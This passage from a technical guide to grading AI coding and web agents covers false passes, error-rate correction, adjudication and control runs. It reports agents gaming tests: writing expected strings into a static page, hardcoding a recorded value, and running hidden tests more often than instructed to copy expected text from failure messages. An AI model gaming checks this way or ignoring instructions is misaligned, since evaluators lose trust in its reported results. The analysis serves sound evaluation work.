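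WorkArena's result suggests that comparing named fields is more reliable than searching prose. But structured checks can also be too narrow. OSWorld's checkers, which examine the state of files and programs, rejected eight valid but unanticipated solutions.

The samples are small. With 23 cases, the true share for WebArena could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. It is a share of recorded failures, not of all correct answers. Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes, so their audit does not measure false passes.

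Some of the verdicts were also hard to judge. Two language models reviewed all 150 cases, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. Among these 104, each model and each group judged between 8% and 20% of the recorded failures to be wrong, counting failures on tasks that were impossible to complete.

These benchmarks grade an agent's answers and the state it leaves a page or computer in, not software it has built. Their error rates therefore can't be applied directly to software tests, but a test that searches a program's output for fixed text can give a wrong result for the same reason.

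### Pages with the right words and no working feature

A text check on a web page can also be too easy to pass, because an agent can simply write the expected words into the page. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool for rebuilding web applications. The tool opens each page of the original in an automated browser, records the text and generates tests that check for this text in the new version. An agent then builds the new version without seeing the original code.

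One of the applications was a to-do list by another developer. The only test that the agent could see for its page looked for three fixed strings. The agent's page contained all three and passed, but it was static. In the same run, the agent had written server code for reading, adding, changing and deleting tasks, but users could not reach it from the page.

A substring check could have detected this if the test had used the feature first. For example, the test could have added a task containing a random word and then looked for that word in the list. A static page would have failed, because the agent could not have known the word when it wrote the page.

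### Text recorded at the wrong moment

The expected text may also be an artifact of how the tool recorded it. Fawcett built an application with an animated counter that rises from 0 to 12,400. The tool recorded the counter's text as "0", while its screenshot showed "104+". The agent that rebuilt the page displayed "104+" permanently, with no code for counting, and passed its tests. After Fawcett improved the recording, another agent displayed the correct final value, "12,400", but still without the animation.

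In another application, the test typed into a text box before the browser had run the code that makes the box work, so the page lost the input. Many web pages have this short delay between appearing and being ready for input. To pass the test, the agent bypassed its web framework's usual input handling and attached its own code directly to the page. Fawcett considers the test at fault because the delay was too short to affect real users. People on slow connections may also type too early, but unless the specification covers that case, the test should wait until the page is ready.

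A fixed string is also unsuitable for matching a value that changes. Fawcett's tool once treated "2,007", a live count of trading cards, as permanent text, and the resulting test passed on some runs and failed on others. The tool runs its tests on the original application before using them, and these trial runs exposed the problem.

### Expected text in failure messages

Fawcett also found that agents could pass hidden tests by copying the expected text from failure messages. In one experiment, agents rebuilt a small site from descriptions of its pages. One description left out wording that the page's hidden test required. The agents were instructed to run the hidden tests only once, at the end, but they were able to run them more often.

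In seven of the nine valid runs, the agent ran the hidden tests at least five times and passed. In the other two, the agent ran them once, as instructed, and failed because its pages contained placeholder text. The test was unfair to these two agents, which had no legitimate way to learn the expected wording. It also gave the other seven credit for copying text from an error message.

Fawcett then added the missing text to the page descriptions, and all eight valid runs in a second batch passed. However, a correction Fawcett made in October 2026 notes that agents still ran the hidden tests between two and five times. The passes therefore don't show whether an agent relied on the description or on the failure messages. Running the hidden tests where agents can't access them, as Rehan did, would keep agents from seeing those messages.

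Most of Fawcett's examples come from single runs on small applications, and he both built the tool and judged the results. He has since withdrawn several other claims in the report. The examples show how text checks can fail, but not how often they do.

### Patterns compared with model graders

Patterns did much better in a test of voice agents. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, had AI agents answer simulated calls about electricity bills and then checked what the agents said and did. In a trial with 97 calls, they graded the same 744 checks with ordinary code, which used regular expressions and a parser for spoken numbers, and with each of two language models. The code agreed with GPT-5.6 Terra on 99.1% of the checks and with GPT-5.6 Luna on 98.9%.

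Some of the 744 checks only read the agent's actions from a log. But agreement was equally high on the 462 that involved speech:

| What the grader checks | Number of checks | Terra agrees with the code | Luna agrees with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used one of a set of phrases. | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| It stated a certain figure while discussing the right topic. | 224 | 223 | 221 |
| It revealed no secret before verifying the caller. | 97 | 95 | 95 |
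| It stated one of several figures. | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| It passed on a figure from its records. | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the SOC 2 study of source code, patterns and a model grader agreed on only 87.5% of items. The materials are too different for a direct comparison, but the voice checks were much narrower, each specifying the value, the permitted tolerance, the topic and the part of the call to examine. A model agreed with the code on 85 of 88 calls when it graded them against these explicit checks, and on 76 when it used general descriptions of success. Meyer and colleagues also changed how they presented the evidence, so the wording of the checks may not explain the whole difference.

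The code's mistakes all came from interpreting speech. It sometimes read a postal code as a quantity, or the number of payments in a plan as its length in months. Spoken numbers have no fixed format. An agent may say "sixty-five fifty-two" for $65.52, but the same words could be the last four digits of a card.

High agreement doesn't prove that either grader is accurate. Meyer and colleagues reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the code was right in eight and the model in seven. As in the SOC 2 study, reviewing only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both graders made.

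### When the specification fixes the format

As with patterns in source code, these cases suggest that a pattern's reliability depends on how strictly the specification fixes the output format. If the specification leaves the wording open, the test author has to anticipate every correct version, and WebArena's string matching did not cover them all.

The format includes anything else the check relies on. Anthropic mentions tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark that ask for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests check only one location. A correct script saved elsewhere fails, no matter how carefully the test compares its output.

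A reference program can define the expected output format without a written description. Because ProgramBench's agents can run the original program, Yang and colleagues consider it fair to test for output that the documentation doesn't specify. Using a reference program works less well for output that changes from run to run, such as the current time.

If the specification leaves the output format open, the evaluator can often specify one before the agent starts. Requiring JSON with named fields is usually enough, but the specification should also give the type of each value. In Fawcett's to-do application, the original and the rebuilt version both return a `status` field, but its value is a number in the original and a word in the rebuilt version. A search for `status` would accept both, even though a program that expects a number could not use the rebuilt version.

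A fixed format mainly prevents false fails. The static to-do page would still have passed its test if the specification had prescribed all three strings. To prevent such false passes, the test has to vary the input so that only a program with the working feature can produce the expected text.

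## Measuring a check's errors and correcting a score

Even a carefully designed check gives some wrong verdicts. An evaluator who knows how often this happens can estimate how far off the score is and sometimes correct it.

### What error rates do to a score

Suppose that an agent writes 100 programs, each for a different task, and that 60 of them are correct. The test suites pass 95% of the correct programs (the true-pass rate) and 20% of the defective ones (the false-pass rate):

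| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Defective | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The agent's score is 65%, five points too high. Of the 65 programs that pass, 57 are correct, so a passing program has a 0.88 probability of being correct.

This probability also depends on the agent. If a weaker agent gets only 30 programs right, the same suites pass 28.5 correct and 14 defective programs on average, and the probability falls to 0.67. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct when the agent usually fails.

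| Programs that are correct | Score | Probability that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | 0.35 |
| 30% | 42.5% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 65% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 95% | 1 |

False passes raise the score and false fails lower it. With these rates, they cancel out when an agent's true score is 80%, so the measured score is too high for agents below that level and too low for those above it. It also shrinks a true gap of ten points between two agents to 7.5.

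### The correction formula

Let *θ* be the share of programs that are correct, *t* the true-pass rate, *f* the false-pass rate and *p* the share that pass. The passing programs are the correct ones that pass and the defective ones that pass:

*p* = *θt* + (1 − *θ*)*f* = *f* + *θ*(*t* − *f*).

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60.

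Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, where *θ* is the share of people who have a disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and the arithmetic is the same for a test suite. The formula can correct the share of programs that pass, but not the share of tests that one program passes.

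The denominator, *t* − *f*, measures how well the check separates correct programs from defective ones. If a check passed 60% of the correct programs and 50% of the defective ones, the evaluator would divide by 0.1, and a one-point error in the score would become a ten-point error in the corrected score. If the two rates were equal, the score would not depend on how many programs were correct.

### When error rates differ between agents

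Measuring error rates takes a lot of work, so an evaluator may want to measure them on one agent's programs and reuse them for another. Suppose agent A is the one with 60 correct programs out of 100. Agent B gets only 55% right, but it has learned to fit its code to visible tests, and 40% of its defective programs pass the check.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 60% | 55% |
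| True-pass rate | 95% | 95% |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 40% |
| Score | 65% | 70% |
| Score corrected with A's rates | 60% | 67% |
| Score corrected with each agent's own rates | 60% | 55% |

The uncorrected scores already put the wrong agent five points ahead. Correcting both scores with A's rates widens the lead to seven points, because the formula divides the difference by 0.75.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, graded the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right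 answers from its wrong ones, with *t* − *f* at about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method starts from the share of correct answers in a hand-labelled sample of each model's work and uses the grader only to refine that estimate. This put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends publishing both error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if *t* − *f* is small or differs between models.

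Coding agents do seem to differ in this way. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent lost 16.6 points and the runner-up lost 12.0, which moved the runner-up to first place. If the stronger tests were always right, the original tests had passed 44% of the leader's defective patches and 35% of the runner-up's. Even a small difference matters when the scores are close. *UTBoost* reports that an Amazon agent led with 55% and devlo had 54.2%, but seven of the Amazon agent's passing patches and three of devlo's were wrong. Without these patches, both agents scored 53.6%.

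An evaluator who adds tests should run them on every compared agent's stored programs, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends, instead of scaling all the published scores by the same factor.

### Estimating the error rates

To measure the error rates, someone has to take a sample of the verdicts and inspect each program closely enough to decide whether its verdict was right. The sample has to include both passes and failures, because some correct programs fail and some defective ones pass.

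Researchers often recheck only the passes or only the fails. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 repaired programs that had passed the benchmark's tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, and the paper gives the false-positive rate as 1.85%. But this is the share of passes that were wrong, which differs from the share of wrong programs that passed. In the example of 100 programs, the first share is 12% (8 of 65) and the second is 20% (8 of 40). In the SOC 2 study, the author did the reverse, rechecking every fail but hardly any passes.

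Suppose now that the agent writes 1,000 programs, and the evaluator adjudicates 100 passes and 100 failures, each chosen at random:

| Verdict | Programs | Adjudicated | Found correct | Estimated number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 650 | 100 | 88 | 572 |
| Fail | 350 | 100 | 9 | 32 |

About 604 of the 1,000 programs are correct, and about 572 of those pass, for an estimated true-pass rate of 95%. About 78 of the 396 defective programs pass, a false-pass rate of 20%. These estimates weight the programs that passed and those that failed by their shares of the full 1,000. Pooling the 200 adjudicated programs without weighting would give a false-pass rate of 12/103, or 12%, because programs that failed the check make up half of the sample but only 35% of all programs.

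For this agent, the sample gives the share of correct programs directly, so the evaluator doesn't need the correction formula. The formula is useful for later programs that nobody has adjudicated, as long as the error rates stay the same.

### Uncertainty

With 200 adjudicated programs, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are correct is about 56% to 65%. The false-pass rate is less certain. Its interval is roughly 11% to 28%, because the estimate depends mainly on the 12 defective programs found among the passes.

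If the evaluator applies the formula to new programs, the errors in *t* and *f* carry over to the result. Lee and colleagues derive the standard error, which they adjust slightly for small samples:

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*_d + *θ*² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*_c ] / (*t* − *f*).

Here *n* is the number of new programs, and *m*_d and *m*_c are the numbers of defective and correct programs used to measure the rates. With 1,000 new programs and 100 of each kind for the rates, the 95% margin around 60% is about 7 points. Treating the rates as exact would give a margin of 4 points. Testing more new programs shrinks only the first term, so the margin would stay above 5 points no matter how many were tested. Adjudicating more programs to measure the rates would reduce it further. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind, then labelling more of whichever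 kind adds more uncertainty.

Too few labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected values were negative.

Adjudicators sometimes can't decide whether a submission is correct. For *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests agents on software for networked games, two experts reviewed a random sample of 195 graded submissions. Three disagreements arose from ambiguous specifications and uncertainty about how to interpret the behaviour. If many cases remain undecided, the evaluator can calculate the result twice, counting them first as correct and then as defective. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends recording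 the share of incorrect patches a check detects together with the share of correct patches it keeps, the number of unresolved cases and the cost.

### Hiding the verdict

Adjudicators who know the original verdict may simply agree with it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, measured this effect in language models. Their benchmark gives programming and data tasks to teams of agents and grades the results with fixed scripts. To audit the scripts, they asked three models to judge 285 results as pass or fail. The models saw the specification, a summary of the agent's files and, at first, the script's verdict. The researchers then repeated the same 285 judgments without the verdict.

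| | Verdict shown | Verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three models | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Passed by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Passed by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.7% | 53.3% |
| Passed by GPT-5.4 Mini | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Passed by the script | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Agreement is measured with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. The apparently strong support for the scripts, a kappa of 0.74, mostly disappeared when the models had to decide for themselves. Kim and colleagues therefore count neither version as independent validation.

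With the verdict hidden, Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini still agreed with the script on 82% and 83% of the results. A judge that failed every result would have agreed more often, because the script failed 85.6% of them. The low agreement doesn't show that the scripts were wrong, because the three models, reading a summary, were not good enough judges to settle the question.

In the benchmark, models acting as verifiers could read the team's code and test logs but not run anything. When they gave a verdict, they approved 49% of the submissions that the scripts had failed. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. They rejected only about 7% of the submissions the scripts had passed. An adjudicator should be able to run the program and look for an input that exposes a fault.

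The verifier gave no valid verdict in nearly half of the runs. Counting these runs as rejections lowers the approval rate for failing submissions from 49% to 22%, so researchers who publish an error rate should say how they treated missing verdicts.

Evaluators should hide the verdict from human adjudicators too. The study of recommendations compared its grader with human labels, but the labelling form showed the grader's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the grader.

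### Control runs

Before using a check on an agent's programs, an evaluator can try it on programs whose correct verdict is already clear:

| Control | Required verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | Pass | An expected result is wrong, or the software that runs the tests is faulty. |
| Empty program | Fail | The tests do not require the feature. |
| Valid alternative to the reference | Pass | The tests enforce a detail that the specification leaves open. |
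| Program with a seeded fault | Fail | No test reaches the fault, or the oracle misses it. |
| Any of these, run several times | The same each time | A test or the environment is unstable. |

Cognition's task authors write the wrong and alternative solutions themselves, while Sion and April tried the builder's and the verifier's tests on seeded faults. The reference implementation is often missing or doesn't work. For 58 of the 90 tasks on their leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found evidence of a solution that the script accepts. They found none for the other 32, so a failure on those could be due to either the agent or the script.

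A regex feature check needs the same treatment. The evaluator should show that the pattern matches a true case and rejects a near miss, a text that looks similar but doesn't meet the requirement. For the log-in limit, the controls might be:

```python
import re

pattern = r'limit\("5\s*(/|per)\s*minute"\)'

should_match = [
    '@limiter.limit("5 per minute")',
    "@limiter.limit('5 per minute')",
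]
should_not_match = [
    '@limiter.limit("50 per minute")',
    '# TODO: add @limiter.limit("5 per minute")',
]

for line in should_match + should_not_match:
    print(bool(re.search(pattern, line)), line)
```

The pattern gets the first line of each list right and the second line wrong. It would have looked reliable if it had been tested only on the first lines, which are easier.

Control runs reveal faults in a check, but they don't measure its error rates, because the evaluator chooses the examples. A suite that catches nine out of ten seeded faults doesn't necessarily have a false-pass rate of 10%.

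### Veritas: auditing official verifiers

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used control runs to audit the official graders of six benchmarks for AI agents, and confirmed defects in all six by running examples. On three of the benchmarks, 33% to 39% of the audited tasks had a defective grader. The rates were lower on the two command-line benchmarks, at 6 of 33 and 3 of 39 usable tasks. The sixth uses a language model to grade every task, and the model changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input twice.

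Most of the defects let wrong work pass. Some graders accepted a result with a required step missing. One grader checked a statistical analysis with five regular expressions, and a single line of code that never runs could satisfy all five. It passed a solution that replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers.

A seeded fault doesn't always make a program wrong, so someone has to inspect the altered versions that pass. For one of the command-line benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of the reference results, and the official tests accepted 44. Manual inspection showed that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, which left 10 false passes. Counting all 44 would have overstated the number more than fourfold.

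They also had an AI agent check the graders' code for defects, and first tested this auditor on controls. It reported nothing on a correct grader and found the planted defect in another. On a real benchmark, it reported 723 defects, but only 158 survived another agent's attempt to refute them. The researchers could test 70 of these by running an example. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2, and one example failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment.

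### VerifierBench: self-tests that only confirm

Agents usually test the checks they write, but they may choose examples that the check is bound to handle. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks without seeing the reference solutions, then ran each grader on hidden examples, which included correct solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and attempts to cheat.

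The models' graders accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with 67% and 95%. At those rates, an agent that got 60% of its programs right would score only a little over 40%. Generated graders thus tend to be too strict, whereas the official graders in the Veritas audit were more often too lenient.

A low rate of false passes can be misleading, because a grader that rejects everything never accepts a wrong solution. In the detailed records for nine models, at least 88% of the false rejections came from graders that rejected every example of their task.

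Yin and colleagues examined 16 overly strict graders to find out why the agents that wrote them had not noticed the problem. Eight agents had tested their graders only on solutions that their mistaken rule allowed. In a task for the plotting library Matplotlib, for example, two graders rejected any change to a folder that a correct fix could edit. Every valid example in the agents' own tests changed files elsewhere, so the tests passed. More examples of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, and neither would wrong solutions, which the grader should reject anyway. The other eight agents submitted their graders without ever getting a valid solution to pass. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each cause is.

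The remedy is to trace each condition in a check back to the specification, then try a correct program that differs in something the specification leaves open. The control runs also need enough variety to expose a bad check. Yin and colleagues made sure their hidden examples would expose three useless graders: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. They also discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official graders were faulty. In 35 of these, the software counted skipped tests as passes.

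### Why a thousand tests are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Tests for the same program often succeed or fail together. If every test of the note service starts by logging in, one fault in the log-in page makes them all fail. If a hundred tests each search for a single lower-case word, passing all of them provides little more evidence than passing one.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses a formula from statistics to describe this. If the average correlation between two tests is *ρ*, then *n* tests are worth about

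*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 tests are worth about 9 and 1,000 tests about 10, and no number of further tests would raise the value above 10. The formula is only a rough guide, because it replaces all the different correlations with an average. But the paper also found that the share of wrong programs a suite detects levels off below 100% as the number of tests grows.

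Removing many tests from a large suite can have little effect on precision, the share of passing programs that are correct. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that randomly removing 60% of the official tests for 500 competition problems lowered precision by 0.63%.

The same problem affects comparisons between agents. If an agent builds 20 programs with 770 tests each, the evaluator has 15,400 results, but a confidence interval that treated them as independent would be far too narrow. The agent's skill varies from program to program, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of programs.

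### One pass rate or a result for each requirement

A program that passes 95% of its tests doesn't necessarily have 95% of its features working. The pass rate gives each requirement a weight equal to its number of tests, which often reflects how easy the tests were to write. Suppose that two versions of the note service take the same 100 tests:

| Requirement | Tests | Passed by version A | Passed by version B |
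|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a note returns an id. | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Search ignores letter case. | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| Deleted notes never reappear. | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Log-in is limited to five attempts a minute. | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 95 |

Both versions score 95%. Version A can't delete notes properly, which would be unacceptable to many customers, while version B makes occasional mistakes in three places. If the customer had asked for five more deletion tests, A's score would have dropped to 90% without any change to the program.

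The full table is more useful than the pass rate or any other single number, because the customer can see which requirements failed and decide how much each one matters. Different single numbers can also rank A and B differently. If a requirement counts only when all its tests pass, A meets three of the four and B only one, but averaging the four pass rates gives A 75% and B 95%.

To make such a table, the test author has to record which requirement each test checks. *GameEngineBench* does this for 1,032 of its 1,114 tests. Of the 821 submissions that ran but failed at least one test, 819 failed a test with a named requirement, so the researchers could say what was wrong with them. The main result in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) is the share of requirements that an agent implemented, with the test pass rate as a supplement.

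Error rates can also differ between requirements. A suite may reliably detect a broken search but often miss notes that return after a restart. An overall false-pass rate would not show this difference, so an evaluator should adjudicate more results for the requirements where a mistake would do the most harm.
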